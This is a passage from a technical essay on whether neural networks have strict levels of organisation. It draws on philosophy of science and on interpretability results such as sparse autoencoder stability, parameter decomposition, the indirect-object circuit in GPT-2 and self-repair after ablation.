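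Potochnik agrees that these strategies are useful but denies that levels contribute anything to them. Scientists can study parts and wholes, or try larger units, without supposing that the units form levels. She notes that "gene" is also ambiguous, but biologists have built many successful theories around genes, and she sees no comparable success for levels.

She also thinks the heuristic does harm because people take it too literally and carry conclusions from one kind of level to another. Simon, for example, emphasised levels that arose through evolution, but his levels included tissues and organs, which she considers more relevant to how an organism develops. Looking for levels may also keep scientists from trying other heuristics, such as thinking in terms of networks of causes that operate across scales.

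Her argument is stronger against the claim that scientists need levels than against the claim that levels sometimes help them. Researchers could do without the word "level", but they often do good work with loose terms. Whether the word misleads more often than it informs is an empirical question, and both sides answer it with examples rather than a systematic count.

### Explanation without realisation

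Rupert (2022), in *Mixed-grain Property Collaboration*, gives up realisation as well as levels. He points out that scientists freely combine whatever resources help them account for their data. Biomedical engineers who study how quickly heart muscle cells multiply, for example, may draw on materials science, the physics of diffusion and the chemistry of nutrients in a single model. Often it isn't clear which level the data are on. When a volunteer presses a key in a psychology experiment, we could say that the whole person pressed it or only the finger, and Rupert doesn't see what scientific problem we would solve by deciding between them.

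On standard philosophical accounts, a lower-level property realises a higher-level one only if it has all the causal powers of the higher-level property, or plays a role that contains its role. Rupert thinks that scientists seldom find properties that match this closely and can explain things perfectly well without them. People with blindsight, for example, report that they see nothing but perform better than chance on some visual tasks. Psychologists may explain this by subconscious perception. A rough account of how the brain could produce the behaviour can remove the mystery, even if nothing in the account corresponds to a subconscious perception. When different cases call for different explanations of this sort, Rupert calls the higher-level property "multiply explainable".

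Applied to a neural network, Rupert's view would relax the demand for an alignment map. Suppose that "the model knows which state the city is in" is a good predictor of whether the model will name the right capital. On this view, researchers could explain why the description works without finding a group of activations that corresponds to the state. Causal abstraction requires such a group. Some explanations may only be able to meet the looser standard, but it is less useful for interventions, because a researcher has to know what to change to make the model answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

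Rupert expects close matches mainly in engineered systems such as computers. Neural networks are only partly engineered, because engineers design the architecture but training sets the weights. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed as expected if there were a close match. Trained networks therefore contain at least some close matches, though one successful swap doesn't show that they are common.

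### No single true decomposition

Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to interpretability. They object to the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They find this assumption in Bereska and Gavves's search for the "true" features and in Sharkey and colleagues' hope of carving networks at their joints. It affects how researchers interpret results such as feature splitting, which looks like a failure of the method only if there was a single correct list of features to find.

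They would instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best decomposition to vary with the goal. Controlling a model's outputs, for example, may require a different decomposition from detecting deception. They also recommend studying behaviour more carefully, including unusual cases and patterns of failure, because two algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary inputs may fail in different ways.

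Unlike Potochnik, they keep the word "levels" and use it in Craver's sense, for mechanisms nested inside others. They add that no level is more real than the others or uniquely mechanistic. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Potochnik accepts that mechanisms are nested and objects only to describing the nesting as levels.

This pluralism does not make every decomposition acceptable. The odd-numbered neurons in an MLP block are still a poor unit, and a causal model that makes false predictions about interventions is still wrong. But researchers may explain away any conflict between two methods by saying that the methods serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues want to distinguish real obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme, and comparing methods on the same network and for the same purpose helps with this. If the methods produce different units that allow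 equally good predictions and interventions, that is good evidence for pluralism. If one set of units does best for every purpose, the idea of a true decomposition becomes much more plausible.

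## Is there a bottom level of basic units?

Researchers have already made comparisons of this sort for features, the usual candidates for the lowest level of a hierarchy. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units break down into simpler ones). The bottom level of a strict hierarchy must meet all three conditions. If two sets were equally good, the hierarchy would have two bottom levels. If the set were incomplete, some circuits would contain things outside it. If its units contained simpler units, there would be another level underneath.

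Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a list of basic units. But the number of latents in an autoencoder has to be chosen before training, and Leask and colleagues studied how much depends on this choice. They used eight autoencoders for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The autoencoders' dictionaries (lists of latents) ranged from 768 to 98,304 entries. They also used two autoencoders for a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

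### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger autoencoder might represent things that a smaller one misses, or it might only divide the same things more finely, which is called feature splitting. Earlier work had found examples of both. In one case, a larger autoencoder had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent at all. In another, a smaller autoencoder had a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data in ordinary characters, while a larger one had three narrower latents, for letters, digits and encoded text.

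To tell these cases apart, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary to another, which they call stitching. This is possible because an autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation $x$ is just a sum with one term per latent:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant. Copying a latent from the larger autoencoder into the smaller one means adding its term to the sum. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the sum now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

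They could not test every combination, so they used a rule of thumb based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. In GPT-2, a latent was usually novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 fell below this threshold. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smallest autoencoder's error exceeded the second-smallest's by more on text where the "make sure" latent was active (3.29 against 2.52) than elsewhere (2.70 against 2.23).

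So the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. The largest one probably is too, since every doubling in size still reduced the error, from 2.72 at the smallest to 1.14 at the largest. This gives us little reason to doubt that there is a bottom level, just as a chemist who knew only half the periodic table would have no reason to doubt that there are elements.

The reconstruction latents are a bigger problem for the idea of basic units, because entries on a correct list shouldn't need replacing when the list gets longer. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller dictionary, as in feature splitting. Others closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as though the larger autoencoder had combined them.

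### Blue squares and Einstein

Leask and colleagues illustrate how features combine by imagining a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape.

Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, all six directions are perpendicular, and the network represents a blue square by adding "blue" to "square". The dictionary of six reconstructs this perfectly with two active latents, each at strength 1. The dictionary of nine also reconstructs it perfectly, but with one latent, which points halfway between "blue" and "square" and has strength $\sqrt{2}$. Training also penalises either the number of active latents or their total strength, and the dictionary of nine has the lower penalty in both cases (1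 rather than 2 for the number, about 1.41 rather than 2 for the strength). An autoencoder with room for nine latents therefore gets a lower loss by learning the combinations, even though the network has only six features.

A dictionary would need 100 latents to represent every combination of ten colours and ten shapes, but 20 to represent the colours and shapes separately. One would therefore expect more combined latents as dictionaries grow.

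The six colour and shape latents are clearly better at representing new combinations. If the training data contained no blue squares, the dictionary of six could still reconstruct one. A dictionary of the other eight combinations couldn't, because every latent that includes "blue" would also add the wrong shape, and latents can't have negative activations to cancel it. If networks generalise by reusing parts, the six look like the real units. But sparse autoencoder training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, regardless of how the network later uses colours and shapes.

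To see whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It learned 2,304 "meta-latents", of which about four were active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others.

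A language model then received descriptions of the meta-latents that were active for a given latent and had to pick out that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size, so the larger dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of latents from smaller dictionaries.

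This is good evidence that latents are not atomic, but weaker evidence about the network's own features. The meta-latents account for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest presumably includes whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, which a model needs to answer questions about him. A network's direction for Einstein might also be close to its directions for other scientists without being built from a "scientist" direction.

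Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely to find them, and suggest that researchers choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

### Different random starts

Even at a fixed size, the result depends on chance, because training starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on an MLP block of the small model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two autoencoders to maximise average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the direction it reads and the direction it writes.

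Only 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no partner in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so they were not all noise, although on average they were harder to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no similar latent. The overlap also shrank as dictionaries grew, whereas if there were canonical units, we would expect larger dictionaries to converge. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

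A much larger repetition had more encouraging results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent has a close match in another run. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

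The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, but removing the unstable ones still did far less damage to both. Unstable latents often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although an automatic method still found convincing explanations for many latents. Stability therefore seems to reflect something the model learns in training, while a plausible explanation may not. But a stable latent isn't necessarily atomic, because 96 autoencoders with enough latents to represent combinations could all learn the same combination, such as "blue square".

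Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the unstable latents from different runs as groups. The groups occupied much the same subspace, even though few individual directions matched. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining a given set of directions, such as a flat plane in three-dimensional space. Different sets of directions can define the same subspace, just as two surveyors can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

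They checked that this could happen using artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 known features, 80 had directions of their own and 20 shared a single plane. Autoencoders learned the 80 almost identically in every run. For the 20 in the plane, a typical latent had about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run.

A defender of strict levels could therefore put subspaces at the bottom instead of directions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite the result as a case where an explanation might hold at a more abstract level while its individual components change, and they recommend treating any choice of unit as a hypothesis. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, a subspace so large that two unrelated groups of that size would overlap considerably by chance.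 The finding suggests that the disagreements between runs are not pure noise, but it doesn't divide this subspace into separate units. Gerasimov and colleagues also point out that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Features that need several dimensions

Some features need more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour, and plotted the activations. The activations for days lay on a loop, and those for colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the typical position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

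A single direction can't represent a loop, such as the days of the week. Position along a direction can only increase or decrease, so if Monday is at one end and Sunday at the other, they are as far apart as possible even though Monday follows Sunday.

A sparse autoencoder can represent the loop with a few latents that are active together and span the loop's plane, or with many latents that each respond to a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders combine both approaches and often use more latents than they need.

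Tiling would explain much of what the other experiments found. A loop has no correct number of tiles or place to start tiling, so feature splitting could continue indefinitely as dictionaries grow, and a different random initialisation could shift all the tiles.

It isn't clear how much of a network is like this. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a kind of autoencoder whose latents can each cover several dimensions. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, a recent language model, most of these latents needed very few dimensions, but a long tail needed more.

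Someone who believes in basic units can accept all of this. The loop of days might well be indivisible, because neither of its two axes means anything alone, and a basic unit doesn't have to be one-dimensional. But then a list of latents would not be a list of units, and researchers would need another way to decide where one unit ends and the next begins.

### Is the autoencoder to blame?

Perhaps the experiments show only that sparse autoencoders are a poor tool. In the example of the coloured shapes, we know the right answer, and the autoencoder still gives the wrong one. Real autoencoders have other known faults. For example, a latent for words that start with L may fail to respond to "lion" because a separate "lion" latent responds instead. The results also depend on the autoencoder's design. In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, autoencoders with an older kind of sparsity penalty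 had almost no unstable latents, though they also reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Some researchers have tried to improve sparse autoencoders with a Matryoshka design, which learns several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so broad latents survive when the larger dictionaries add detail. According to Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, this design reduces both splitting and combining but still leaves latents that are redundant and vary between runs. They retrained such an autoencoder seven times on Gemma 2 2B, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions, and ended up with a core of 197 out of about 65,000. However, every round began with frozen copies of weights from the previous core, so the survival of these latents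 doesn't show that each round found them independently.

A more radical fix is to decompose the weights instead of the activations, because the weights carry out the computation that produces the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. Most of the team work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, or in the MATS research programme. Two of them, Bussmann and Sharkey, had also worked on the paper about canonical units.

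### How to split up a network's weights

The method begins by writing each matrix $W$ of the network's weights as a sum:

$$W = u_1v_1^{\top} + u_2v_2^{\top} + \dots + \Delta$$

Each term $u_cv_c^{\top}$ is a parameter component. It is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, which measures how far the input points along the direction $v_c$ and outputs that amount of the direction $u_c$. (Bushnaq and colleagues call these terms subcomponents, because several could belong to one larger component, but they rarely needed to group them.) There may be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the components leave out, and training pushes it towards zero.

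Next, a second network takes the model's activations as input and gives every component an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. Training penalises the total importance, which pushes the number of important components down.

The method then tests the importances by multiplying each component by a number between its $g$ and 1 and running the model again. A component with importance 1 stays as it is, but one with importance 0 may be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. The model's output should hardly change, whatever the combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses some random ones and some adversarial ones, which an optimisation procedure picks to change the output as much as possible.

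A final penalty applies to components that are important on many inputs, to encourage the method to split any component that does two unrelated jobs.

A small example shows what can go wrong if we don't require every combination to work. Suppose a layer copies two numbers. The natural decomposition has one component for each number, and the input (0.6, 0.8) requires both. A misleading decomposition could add a special component for exactly this input, with $u = v = (0.6, 0.8)$. This component reproduces the input by itself, because $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the decomposition seems simpler, using one component where the natural one uses two. But with a special component for every training input, it would describe the layer only as a giant lookup table.

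Now suppose the dishonest decomposition also has a special component for the input (1, 0). The component for (0.6, 0.8) supposedly doesn't matter for this input, so the test may leave it on. If it does, that component adds $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$, and the output is (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). In the natural decomposition, the component that copies the second number outputs zero on this input, so it makes no difference whether it is on or off.

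The same test would favour six units over nine in a layer that passes on three colours and three shapes. If the layer had a component for each combination, the one for blue circles would also respond to a blue square, because both are blue.

### What the method found

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and applied the method to it. They allowed for 38,912 components in its 24 matrices, and about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, only 205 were important at any one position in the text.

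The important components capture much of the model's behaviour but not all of it. The original model's average error in predicting the next token (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71. With the unimportant components turned down at random, the loss was 2.84. With all of them switched off, it was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to compare with the parameter components. Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders, and Lindsey and colleagues used them in place of MLP blocks when tracing the Dallas sentence. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, the parameter components increased error less than the transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under each of three ways of counting the parts.

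That comparison was somewhat unfair, because the transcoders were trained to imitate individual blocks, whereas the parameter components were trained to preserve the final output. With matching objectives, the best transcoders did better than the parameter components, but only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained on clean inputs from the original model raised the error by as little as 0.18 when tested on clean inputs, but by around 3 when their inputs already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The parameter components raised the error by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. This is some reason to think that the parameter components capture what the blocks compute, while the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors.

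The results on feature splitting bear most directly on whether there is a bottom level. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available components. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure of 10,000), and accuracy stayed about the same. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

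They also checked how many units in a small version had more than one close match in a large version, which is a sign of splitting. The figure was 57% for one type of transcoder and 2.7% for the parameter components. The count of components in use is better evidence, because parameter components from different runs tend not to resemble each other much, and a component with no close match can't be counted as split.

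The method also divided up the attention layers, which other methods have struggled to do. An attention head determines how much information to take from each earlier position by comparing a "query" from the current position with "keys" from the earlier ones. Each layer of this model has six heads. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every query and key component was spread across more than one head, and most had some weight in all six.

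A component can have weight in several heads without having an effect in all of them, so the researchers also ran an ablation. One query component seemed to direct attention to the most recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to those tokens in every head that had attended to them. Another component, which helps to recognise phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", was mostly in one head, with a smaller share in a second. If these components are the basic units, a single unit can be spread over several heads instead of being contained in one.

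In a final experiment, they rewrote one component by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, but they had picked a favourable case, and a standard retraining method achieved the same result with fewer side effects when it used 947 examples.

### Doubts about a single correct list

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition withstands a brief search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant components, but not a long one. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions don't change. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so some of these combinations wreck the model's output.

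Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to resist every possible attack, because an attacker can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused components. They have no principled way to decide how much resistance is enough, so they suggest basing it on the ablations researchers might realistically want to perform. This is sensible, but it makes the list of important components depend partly on what people want to do with the decomposition, which fits the pluralism of Williams and colleagues better than a strict hierarchy. Bushnaq and colleagues also lack a general measure of how simple a component is, and they describe their penalties as stand-ins for one.

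The biggest problem for a defender of canonical units is what happened when they repeated the decomposition from different random starts. For each unit in one run, they found the most similar unit in another run and averaged the similarities:

| Units compared | Average similarity of best match |
|---|---|
| Parameter components, direction read | 0.52 |
| Parameter components, direction written | 0.48 |
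| Parameter components before training | 0.13 |
| Transcoders for single layers, usual training | 0.81 |
| Transcoders for single layers, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The parameter components agree far better than chance, but less well than ordinary transcoders. Training on the final output seems to be part of the reason for this gap, since transcoders trained this way did no better than the parameter components. Many different sets of parts can produce the same output, and requiring them to imitate each layer's activations rules some of them out.

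Bushnaq and colleagues say they find the idea of a single correct decomposition appealing but aren't sure it is right. Networks may learn easily because many different settings of the weights work well. In the same way, there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to the network. If so, the method could be free of feature splitting and still not find a unique list of components.

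An experiment on a larger model could help settle this, but only if the decomposition reproduced nearly all of the model's performance. At present, two runs might produce different decompositions because the network can be divided in two equally good ways, or because both decompositions are incomplete.

Suppose researchers decomposed a large current model many times, varying the random start and the number of available components, and every version preserved the model's behaviour even under a long adversarial search. If the number of components in use always levelled off at about the same value, and the same components (or the same small subspaces) kept appearing, there would be a strong case for basic units. The case would be stronger still if a method that works on different principles also found them. If the runs instead kept producing different components that were equally few, simple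 and faithful, flaws in the method would no longer explain the differences, and the model would have no unique set of basic units.

The outcome could also be mixed, as it was for the 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Some units would recur in nearly every run, while the rest of the network could be divided up in several equally good ways. The set of recurring units would then be unique but would not cover the whole network, and any complete list would include some units missing from another equally good list.

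## Do features and circuits line up with a network's parts?

A hierarchy requires more than a perfect list of basic units. Circuits must also consist entirely of those units (stepwise composition), and the units and their arrangement must determine what each circuit does (realisation by parts). Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on attention heads, because the architecture already defines the boundaries between heads.

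### A sum that every later part can use

In a transformer, any part can use what any earlier part produced. Let $x_0$ be the list of numbers for a token when it enters the network, and let $a_k$ and $m_k$ be what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ add to it. After $L$ layers, the residual stream is

$$x_L = x_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_L + m_L)$$

A head in layer 10 can directly use what a head in layer 3 added. Layers are stages of processing, not levels of description, so skipping them doesn't break a hierarchy. But it lets a circuit combine very different kinds of input. A single head's input might include a word straight from the text, the output of one other head, and the joint effect of a thousand neurons. Researchers have to examine a circuit's components to find out whether they all belong to one level.

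### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. On 100,000 sentences like this, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

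One way to do the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the position of the first "John" |
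| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry this information to the final "to", where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to names and lower their scores |
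| Backup name mover heads | Take over from the name movers if someone removes them |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its output along one route with the output it would have produced if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and they measured how much the gap shrank. Three heads that directly raised the gap were the name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they gave them the model's representations of various names and converted the output into word scores. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

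They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads mostly pass on the *position* of the first "John" rather than the name. When they altered the position information coming from the induction and duplicate token heads, the gap fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the name but kept its position, the gap fell less than 8% as much.

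Researchers also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With such a sentence, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John".

This is good evidence that the heads work together as described, but the behaviour also depends on components outside the list of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, and when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

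The heads also have functions outside this circuit. Researchers already knew induction heads from a different task, in which the heads raise the score for "B" when "A" appears again after an earlier "A B". In the indirect-object circuit, they instead supply a position, a function that a description based only on the earlier task would have missed.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the gap fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to move the name, and the researchers chose the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

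Backups make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task, either of which can do it alone. A researcher who finds only one of them can switch off everything else and still get perfect performance. To learn that the known circuit is incomplete, the researcher has to remove it from the full model and see that the model can still do the task.

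Wang and colleagues turned this into a general test, in which removing the same heads from the circuit alone and from the full model should have the same effect. The circuit alone preserved 87% of the gap between the names, and it passed the test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that nobody could interpret.

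The name movers are also an awkward case for Craver's test of working parts, which requires that changing a part changes what the whole does. They produce much of the answer in the intact model, yet removing all of them hardly affects the answer.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary, by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it.

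Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own term in the residual stream adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much the score changes when they replace the layer's output and let everything after it respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers lose an input they may need.

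In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 caused those of layer 20 to raise the answer's score more than before. Late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the leading answer's score, but they lowered it less once the heads promoting that answer were ablated. Compensation was strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

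The same experiments also give some support to the idea of strict levels. Attention layers other than the one that compensated barely changed, and McGrath and colleagues describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled". This is roughly what Simon's near-decomposability predicts, at least for whole layers on factual prompts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but its size varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded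 the head's original contribution, so ablating a head that had apparently been helping raised the correct word's score.

Some self-repair happens without backups. Before computing the final scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. Self-repair also comes from neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output and cancel less once the head is removed. A few neurons often did much of this cancelling, but which neurons did so varied from text to text.

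They also found that the "backup" heads move names in other kinds of text even when the network is intact. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups moved names in the indirect-object task too. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do in one task, given what earlier heads have already done.

### What depends on the rest of the network

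Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "Austin" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.3. If a researcher removes the head but holds the neuron at its usual value, the score falls by 1. If another head can replace the first one completely, the score doesn't fall at all. The head has the same weights and the same output in each case, so a researcher can't tell how much the answer depends on it by studying the head alone.

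This undermines the hope of giving each part a role in isolation and then adding up the roles, though it doesn't refute realisation by parts for the whole network, whose parts include the neuron and the other head. Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to a song region recover their song. They also describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant brain area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced it in both hemispheres, it did not recover in time. Silencing one side alone would have suggested that neither side mattered much.

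Newer work suggests that backups in language models also respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by measuring how the remaining heads' importance changes after researchers remove a chosen set. It reports that when the true name movers were removed, the method identified the backup heads with a score of about 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.40 when researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) also describes self-repair in networks that make predictions from tables of data, although one such network typically did not recover from changes to its early layers.

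### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts do the same thing all along, although the word "backup" suggests that they wait until something fails. They had four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classify statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

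Instead of simply deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their signal by degrees. They call the setting the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value from the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two, so it carries no information about which statement is true. They then measured how much some later part $r$ contributed to the correct answer at each dose, and found that the results fell close to a straight line:

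$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the later part contributes when the signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the part a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative. With invented values of $-0.5$ for $\mathrm{own}_r$ and $-1.5$ for $\gamma_r$, the part contributes $-2$ in the normal model, $-0.5$ when the signal is absent and $+1$ when it is reversed. The part follows the same rule in all three cases, although it seems to switch on to compensate for the lost signal. If it did switch on, its contribution would stay constant until the signal became weak enough and then jump.

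Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at held-out doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The researchers could partly predict the size of a part's response from the weights alone, by checking how well what the main neuron writes lines up with what the later part reads. In GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

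This may also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, removes the signal, but many ablations set it to 0 instead. On the true statement, this is a dose of $-2$, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false one, it is a dose of $+2$, which doubles the strength of the signal for "false". The same ablation can therefore have opposite effects on two nearly identical inputs.

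The result makes parts look more stable than the word "self-repair" implies, but it comes mostly from one simple task and from parts the researchers selected for promoting or suppressing words connected with truth. The rule also holds only between the normal and reversed signals, and the response levels off beyond that range. Three of the ten heads in the indirect-object circuit didn't follow the rule.

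### Features that belong to no single layer

Heads may simply be the wrong parts to look at. In the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues used for the Dallas sentence, the nodes are features and the arrows show how much one feature affects another on a particular text. These features don't belong to single layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in every later layer. The reconstructed output of the MLP block in layer $k$ is

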